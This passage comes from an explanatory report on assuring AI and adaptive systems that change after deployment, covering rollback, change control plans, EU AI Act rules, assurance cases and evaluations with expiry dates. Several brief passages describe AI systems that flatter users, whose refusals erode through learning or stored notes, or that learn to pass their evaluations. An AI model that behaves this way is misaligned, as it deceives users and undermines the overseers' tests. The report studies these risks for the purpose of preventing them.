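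Control barrier functions make the takeover less abrupt. In the same example, the function is the spare distance, h = d − v²/(2b), and h may fall no faster than αh, where α is a chosen constant. This limit tightens as h shrinks, so h never becomes negative. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, a car with 20 metres to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 metres to spare it must brake at half strength, and with none it must brake fully. Software can make the smallest change to the learner's command that satisfies the rule.

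Shields apply a similar idea to separate choices, such as a warehouse robot's next move. They block any action that could make a collision unavoidable.

All these limits depend on a model that predicts what each action would do. If the controller uses a learned model, accurate predictions on average are not enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

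Limits on the system's actions also alter the data it learns from. The records will contain no outcomes for blocked actions, and if the log shows the learner's command instead of the one that the shield substituted, the good results of the shield's command will be wrongly attributed to the learner's. Engineers should record both commands.

Conservative exploration limits how much reward a learner loses by trying new options, and it doesn't need a detailed model of the world. The learner may try something unproven only if its total reward would stay above, say, 90% of what a trusted policy would have earned, even if the trial earned nothing. Suppose the trusted policy earns 0.5 units per round. After following it for 1,000 rounds, the learner has 500 units and could go 111 rounds without earning anything before breaking the 90% rule. Like a regret bound, this rule limits the total loss, not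 the harm from any single trial, so it is better suited to systems whose mistakes lose clicks than to those whose mistakes injure people.

### Adaptive control in the X-15 and F-15

Engineers have tested these ideas for decades on aircraft with controls that adapt in flight. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had a Honeywell control system, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain. The gain determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. It has to be high in thin air and low in dense air, where the same movement has much more effect. The MH-96 kept the gain as high as it could without setting off a sustained oscillation.

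On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. According to NASA's published history, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb, and the plane drifted off its heading near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. At about 230,000 feet it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate, and the oscillation kept the system from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became increasingly violent until the aircraft broke apart.

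The accident board blamed the loss of control on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a contributing factor. So the adaptive system does not seem to have caused the spin, but it failed during the recovery. For 64 earlier flights without such an accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of only about 5% on the risk per flight, and those flights provided little evidence about recovering from a hypersonic spin. An aircraft also has no fallback as simple as a car's brakes.

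NASA introduced learning more gradually in later tests on a modified F-15. In flights that the engineer Williams-Hayes reported in 2004, a neural network learned how the aircraft was responding, but its output did not reach the controls, so the engineers could compare its estimates with flight data at no risk to the aircraft.

In later flights, the network did adjust the controls while the aircraft simulated a jammed tail surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the pilot and the controls tended to overcorrect each other in roll. Pilots also adapt, so testing the network without one could not have established how they would behave together.

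### Staged release, rollback and freezing

Software companies use a similar sequence. A new version may first run in shadow mode, where it makes decisions that nobody acts on. The company then releases it to a small share of users, and to more users if monitoring detects no problems. If a version causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

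The company still has to recognise the harm, which may take months to appear. Some effects also appear only in a large release. For example, a navigation app that jams side streets when everyone uses it may cause no jams in a trial with 1% of drivers.

If a release goes wrong, the company can roll back to an earlier version if it kept one. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built for the US Navy that stores two sets of weights, an active set that learns and a reserve set that rarely changes. The active set may replace the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards, and a human supervisor can be required to approve the change. A monitor can notify people, start retraining or shut the system down. Live images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy on them and instead uses confidence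 scores, which correlated with accuracy in tests.

Their experiments also show that returning to an old version can be useless. The system classified images of digits that gradually rotated, and a classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was right only 22% of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining extended the system's useful range when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. In that case, shutting down or handing over to a person may be the only safe response.

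Freezing the learning has the same weakness. It stops a bad signal from further damaging the weights, but it also stops the model from adapting, and the frozen model continues to influence its users. A less drastic option is to keep training but require each update to pass a check, or update gate, before it is deployed. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated metal-printing process in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*. Their system retrains the model when it detects a shift, and replaces the old model only if a statistical test shows that the new one predicts better.

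Rollback can also fail because the bad version has already changed users' habits and circumstances. Users remember their experience with it, and restoring the earlier GPT-4o could not undo a message that a user had sent on the flattering version's advice. The theory of performative prediction usually leaves out such lasting effects, because it assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use and that restoring the old model therefore restores the old conditions. If users' habits move only a tenth of the remaining way back to normal each week, about two thirds of the change is still there after four weeks, and nobody has tested the restored model on users with those changed habits.

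A bad version may leave some of its damage in the company's own files. Its logs can bring the fault back if they enter the next round of training, and an agent's stored notes remain after the weights are changed unless somebody restores an earlier copy of the notes too. A usable rollback plan therefore has to cover the weights, memory, tools and training data, with a record of which version produced each item.

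The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, say that an update strategy should define the immediate actions to take, how to judge the impact of an alert and how to correct the problem. Rollback is a sensible first step if an update caused the fault, but if the world changed, the old version may be worse than the new one. A company can compare the two by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version. This shows how well the old version works in current conditions, but not how well it would work for people who have spent months with the new one.

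## What regulators and safety standards require of systems that change

An approval normally covers one version of a product, so regulators need rules for products that change afterwards. They can require a new approval for every version, agree to some changes in advance, or keep re-examining the product while people use it. Aviation regulators take the strictest approach, while medical regulators and the European Union accept some changes that the maker planned before approval. Continuous re-examination is still mostly a proposal.

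### Aviation

Under the FAA roadmap of July 2024, a manufacturer may retrain a learned system on flight data and install the new version, but every version has to go through safety assurance. Flight data can reveal faults quickly, but the time needed for assurance limits how often the manufacturer can correct them. The FAA therefore wants methods that scale the assurance work to the size of the revision.

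A system that learns in flight has too many versions to check one by one. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or come from safeguards in the operating environment. This may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gave this work a lower priority and expected it to stay at the earliest research stage for more than three years, which means until at least mid-2027.

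The roadmap also raises the question of why a backup controller isn't used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. In the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle, a controller that only brakes is safe but can't drive anywhere. The question is harder to answer for an aircraft, because its backup has to keep flying.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning likewise deals only with models that are frozen before approval. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the main industry standard together. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue also covers only models that do not adapt in use, and only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes any function whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the two most serious of aviation's five categories of failure.

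The first issue therefore also excludes reinforcement learning, even for a controller that learns in a simulator and never changes afterwards. A second issue should cover it. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either qualified or not, and a model that changes between flights does not fit that description.

In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Without a published standard, even manufacturers of frozen systems have had to agree their methods with regulators project by project.

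### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some changes in advance through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. When the FDA first proposed the idea in 2019, the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked before sale.

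A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that estimates a patient's risk of dying or having a major complication within 30 days of an operation. Its plan might contain:

- **Description of the changes.** The company will retrain the model every six months on new patients from the same kinds of hospital, with the same inputs and for the same purpose.
- **Protocol for making and testing them.** Each version must meet fixed accuracy limits on 5,000 recent operations that the company did not use for training, both overall and for patients over 80. If a version fails, the old one stays in use.
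- **Assessment of their impact.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, such as better estimates for older patients and worse ones for rare operations, and explains how the tests control those risks.

Using the software for children or adding scans as an input would fall outside this plan, so the company would have to consider whether it needed a new authorisation.

The details of the protocol matter more than having a plan. If the plan only required each version to be nearly as good as the last, performance could decline gradually, a problem known as bio-creep. The software may also affect the outcomes it is tested on, because surgeons take extra care with patients it rates as high-risk. This effect could go undetected even if the software met every accuracy limit, unless the plan specified how the company would account for the care patients received.

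A change can also be safe for one system and harmful to another that uses its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a European think tank, describes a hospital risk score that feeds a separate ward system, which sounds an alarm sooner for high-risk patients. The maker of the score recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the ward system, but it now receives scores unlike those in its tests.

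Suppose the update moves 50 patients from high risk to low risk, and ten of them later deteriorate. If the ward system catches 95% of cases at its sensitive setting and 80% at its less sensitive one, the expected number of missed cases in this group rises from 0.5 to 2. The new score may still be better overall. But neither maker's tests would necessarily measure this effect, and the rules for each product do not make it obvious who should. (The series that includes the CERRE paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its content.)

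### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets those requirements. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", it legally counts as a new system and needs another assessment. As CERRE explains, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

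Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* text, changes to a system that continues to learn are explicitly not substantial if the provider set them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The EU AI Act therefore permits online learning in high-risk systems, provided it stays within limits the provider has already assessed.

Drawing those limits is difficult. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants:

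- If the retailer also uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance records and starts analysing video, the change is probably substantial.
- If it retrains the system on the latest 12 months of applications, accuracy may shift between demographic groups even though the data are of the same kind.
- If it lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu, the risks may change although the code and training data do not.
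- If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated this.

A provider can reduce the need for later assessments by describing the planned changes broadly at the start, but a description like "The system will learn from new applications" would cover almost anything. A more useful limit might be that the system rejects no more than 8% of qualified applicants from any group. To check that limit, the retailer would need to find out which rejected applicants were qualified, for example by having experts review a random sample of rejected applications.

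Under Article 43 of the Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including employment and education. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and medical devices follow their own procedures. The provider of a hiring system can therefore approve its own limits on later changes without outside review, whereas the FDA reviews a change plan before authorising it. Authorities can still investigate a hiring system after its release.

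CERRE points to the EU's general product guidance, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification has not affected. With a neural network, however, it may be impossible to identify those aspects without running the tests, since training on something as unrelated as school maths can weaken a model's refusals.

#### The rule on feedback loops

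The Act also partly addresses self-induced shift. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A lender whose system learned continuously from the applicants it accepted would probably have to address its selective labels under this rule.

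The rule does not cover a frozen model that changes its own inputs, such as the hospital model described earlier, which flags patients likely to return. Whether the rule covers batch retraining is less clear. *Recital 128*, which helps to interpret the Act, describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A system that developers retrain by hand every month may not fit that description, although its data can contain the same feedback.

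The rule's focus on biased outputs leaves another gap. In performative prediction, retraining can make the results worse even though the model accurately describes the current data at every step. Other duties may help, particularly Article 15's requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their life, whether or not they learn.

#### Dates and older systems

Neither the feedback rule nor the other high-risk requirements applied by December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, set these dates:

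| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance and a template for plans to monitor systems after release | 2 September 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

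The amendments did not change Article 43(4), the rule on planned changes. They moved machinery into the group of products regulated mostly under their own safety laws, so these provisions will not apply directly to a factory robot that learns.

Most high-risk systems released before the requirements start to apply will be exempt until their designs undergo "significant changes". This could discourage safety improvements, because a company might keep an outdated model to stay exempt. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to gradual learning. A hiring system released in November 2027 might be very different three years later, even though nobody redesigned it.

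The European Union's AI Act relies on monitoring to find problems that the first assessment missed. Its recitals describe monitoring after release as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. But a provider that monitors only overall accuracy could follow its own monitoring plan and still miss the delayed harms and hidden errors that such systems can cause.

### General-purpose models

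A hiring system has a stated purpose and an original assessment, so a regulator can compare later versions with both. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, usually have no such baseline. CERRE notes that the test for a substantial modification therefore fits them poorly.

For these systems, a new use can matter more than a new version. If a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if the chatbot has not changed. If its personnel staff merely use the chatbot to summarise applications, the company's legal position is less clear. An agent with access to the company's files might begin ranking applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE thinks the existing rule does not suit such cases because it assumes that somebody deliberately chose the new use.

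The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". AI companies routinely give unreleased versions to some users in A/B tests, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers these tests. The question is especially difficult for a production loop like Cursor's, which trains each version on users' reactions to the previous one. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for real-world tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

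Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. A signatory must update a model's safety report if it has reason to think that its case that the risk is acceptable no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

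A rule based on material changes can miss a long series of small ones if a company assesses each update separately. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with this by calling for a full assessment once changes added up to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. That prevents small updates from escaping assessment indefinitely, but a company that released a version every five hours could make 876 releases in the six months between full assessments.

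Whether stored memory counts as a change depends on whether a rule covers the model or the whole system. Article 43(4) refers to changes in the "system and its performance", which is broad enough to include memory. CERRE's list of changes that could alter a system's risks includes new data sources, tools and standing instructions, as well as new weights. An agent's stored notes can have similar effects, so including them would be consistent. A rule that covered only training would miss cases like the programming agent described earlier, whose saved notes weakened its refusals.

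### Which parts of an assurance case survive retraining

A developer that has to justify each new version would like to reuse as much of the old assurance case as possible. Researchers at the University of York created AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning components in six stages that run alongside development. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that a developer who retrains a model would currently have to repeat the whole process. They propose reassessing only the parts that the change affects.

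Take the earlier stop-sign detector, and suppose that the authorities redesign the sign. The developer retrains the detector on photographs of old and new signs. The table gives a plausible division of the work:

| AMLAS stage | Evidence about the detector | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What it does in the car and which hazards it affects | Probably still valid |
| Requirements | It must miss fewer than 0.2% of signs without a warning | Probably still valid |
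| Data | The photographs represent the roads where it will work | Check the new photographs and the mix of old and new signs |
| Model learning | How the developer trained the model, and why that method is suitable | Update |
| Verification | Results on independent test cases | Repeat, including tests on old signs |
| Deployment | The detector works with the rest of the car | Repeat the tests that its new outputs could affect |

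Transfer assurance is named after transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest choosing a retraining method partly for how much assurance work it saves. Evidence about what the fixed layers detect may still be useful after such an update. But changing even the last layer alone can change every output, so the old test results for the whole detector can't be assumed to still hold.

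The method also uses the assurance case to decide what to monitor. Each assumption in the case suggests a check:

- Suppose a case assumes that a car meets a certain hazard once in every 10 hours of driving. A monitor can count how often the model reports that hazard and alert the developer if the rate changes.
- If engineers trained a speech recogniser on adults, a monitor can look for children's voices.
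- If fog reduces a camera's accuracy, a moisture sensor can show when conditions are outside the tested range.
- If a car on a British motorway detects a 30-mile-per-hour sign, its location suggests that the detection is wrong, even though nobody has labelled the image.

These checks are often easier than measuring accuracy directly, because the correct answer is rarely available to the car. But if they rely on the model's own output and the detector starts to miss a hazard, the monitor may report that the hazard has become rarer.

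When a monitor raises an alarm, experts decide which parts of the case it affects. Restricting the system's use is sometimes better than retraining it. For example, an operator might forbid the speech recogniser's use with children or keep the car off the road in fog. This reduces what the system can do, but leaves the model unchanged and keeps the evidence for its remaining uses valid.

Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining, which gives people time to study each change. Their process would suit a car whose software changes every few months. Experts could not practically assess every update to a model that changes several times a day, so its developers would have to assess a class of permitted updates in advance.

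### Assurance cases linked to live evidence

A dynamic assurance case connects individual claims to data from the running system. If the data contradict an assumption, software marks every claim that depends on that assumption as open again. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store.

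The robot visits four points in a fixed order and must avoid known hot spots. It slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold and stops for retrieval if it exceeds a higher one. Its designers use mathematical models to check that the controller follows these rules, and they link each result to the claim it supports. The proposed process for a later change is:

1. Collect the change to the system, the monitor logs, any incident reports and the claims that have reopened.
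2. Trace which other claims depend on the affected evidence, and classify each as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Rank the invalid and uncertain claims by safety importance and by the cost of new evidence, which the designers estimated in advance.
4. Rerun automatic checks where possible, and have people review complex or high-stakes claims.
5. Record the new evidence and adjust the monitors to match it.

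Each claim can also have a confidence score and a minimum, such as 0.95, below which the claim is reopened. The score is only as reliable as the method used to calculate it. For example, a claim that a model never reveals private data might keep a high score for months because no monitor can detect a leak.

This would address a known problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that analyses of a change's impact tend to be too pessimistic, which creates unnecessary work. However, they implement only the design stage, and their software updates the case automatically for just one of the two kinds of mathematical check. Their robot has a specified route and controller, so its designers can state exactly what to prove. Linking a claim such as "does not manipulate vulnerable users" to live evidence is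 much harder.

Reopening a claim should also affect what the system is allowed to do. If the robot's battery model proves inaccurate, the robot can return or wait for retrieval while engineers investigate. A hospital may not be able to switch off a monitoring system as easily, so the system's assurance case should state in advance which functions may continue while a claim is open, and for how long.

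### Proposals for evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of continually learning systems should have a stated period of validity and clear triggers for retesting. It gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. When the assistant refuses a request, many users explain that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns that giving way usually leads to a good outcome, its refusals can weaken over thousands of conversations without any attack.

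The proposal includes several ways to keep track of such changes, none of them fully developed.

**Drift bounds** require a new evaluation when a system has changed too much from the version that evaluators tested. It is hard to choose what to measure. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, ten of which ask for help with a dangerous weapon, and a rule allows up to 2% of the answers to change. The system could begin to help with all ten and remain within the limit. Separate limits for the most dangerous behaviours would catch this, but only for behaviours that evaluators thought to test. Limits on the size of weight changes cannot replace limits on behaviour, because a small change in weights can have large effects.

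**Update logs** record what a system learned from deployment, so that investigators can trace a later fault. For text memories, the log can contain the notes. For changes to weights, a useful log would need to include the training data, the reward, the training settings and the resulting checkpoint. Keeping these records makes faults easier to reproduce but creates a privacy risk, because it means storing users' conversations for longer.

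A system could keep its safety behaviours in a stable component while another component learned. Current language models are not divided this way, because the same weights support both safety and ability. A filter outside the model is easier to keep fixed, but as the model learns, it may produce new kinds of harmful output that the filter does not detect.

Continuous certification would give regulators current data on the system instead of a report from before its release. They would need the power to stop an update and staff who could interpret the data, or they might see a problem develop without being able to intervene.

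Researchers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. If they had found 50 features that produce refusals, testing those might be faster than trying thousands of prompts. The Initiative acknowledges, however, that current methods mostly describe fixed models. An update could move the same behaviour to different features, or leave the 50 features intact while other parts of the network learned to override them.

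#### Speed and cost

A slow evaluation can be out of date before it is finished. If testers need two weeks and the developer releases a version every five hours, the system will have gone through 67 releases by the time the report appears. Either the developer has to wait for the results before releasing another version, or the testers have to assess limits that apply to every version.

A learning system could also learn from frequent evaluations how to pass them. Testers can avoid much of this problem by testing a copy of the system with learning turned off, then deleting the copy. They would need to copy the system's memory as well as its weights, and keep the test questions and results out of later training data.

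Cost is a more persistent objection. If a full evaluation costs $100,000, repeating it every month costs $1.2 million a year. A large AI company could easily pay this, but a small maker of medical software might stop updating its product. Strict rules could then leave patients with an outdated model. Scaling the evaluation to the size of the change, as the FAA and Picardi and colleagues propose, would reduce the cost if the developer can show which evidence the change affects.

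#### When waiting is more dangerous than changing

Safety sometimes requires a fast update. Suppose a new strain of infection causes a hospital's sepsis model to miss 30 extra cases a month. If the hospital waits three months for a full evaluation of a corrected model, it misses 90 extra cases. If it instead releases the corrected model immediately, suppose there is a 90% chance that the model works and a 10% chance that it causes 100 extra missed cases before staff withdraw it. Even if the hospital then returned to the old model for a full three months, it would miss an average of 0.1 × (100 + 90) = 19 extra cases.

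The calculation favours a fast update only because staff would notice a bad update and withdraw it. If the update's errors were hard to see, or a single failure could be catastrophic, waiting might be safer. A change plan could cover both situations by letting the maker release an urgent correction to a few hospitals first, with the old model running alongside it, while the full evaluation continued.

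Switching off a useful medical model on the day its evaluation expires could cause more harm than using it for another month. An expiry rule could instead stop further learning, restrict the model to its best-tested uses and set a deadline for new evidence. A model with frozen weights should have an expiry date too, because its patients and their treatment continue to change.
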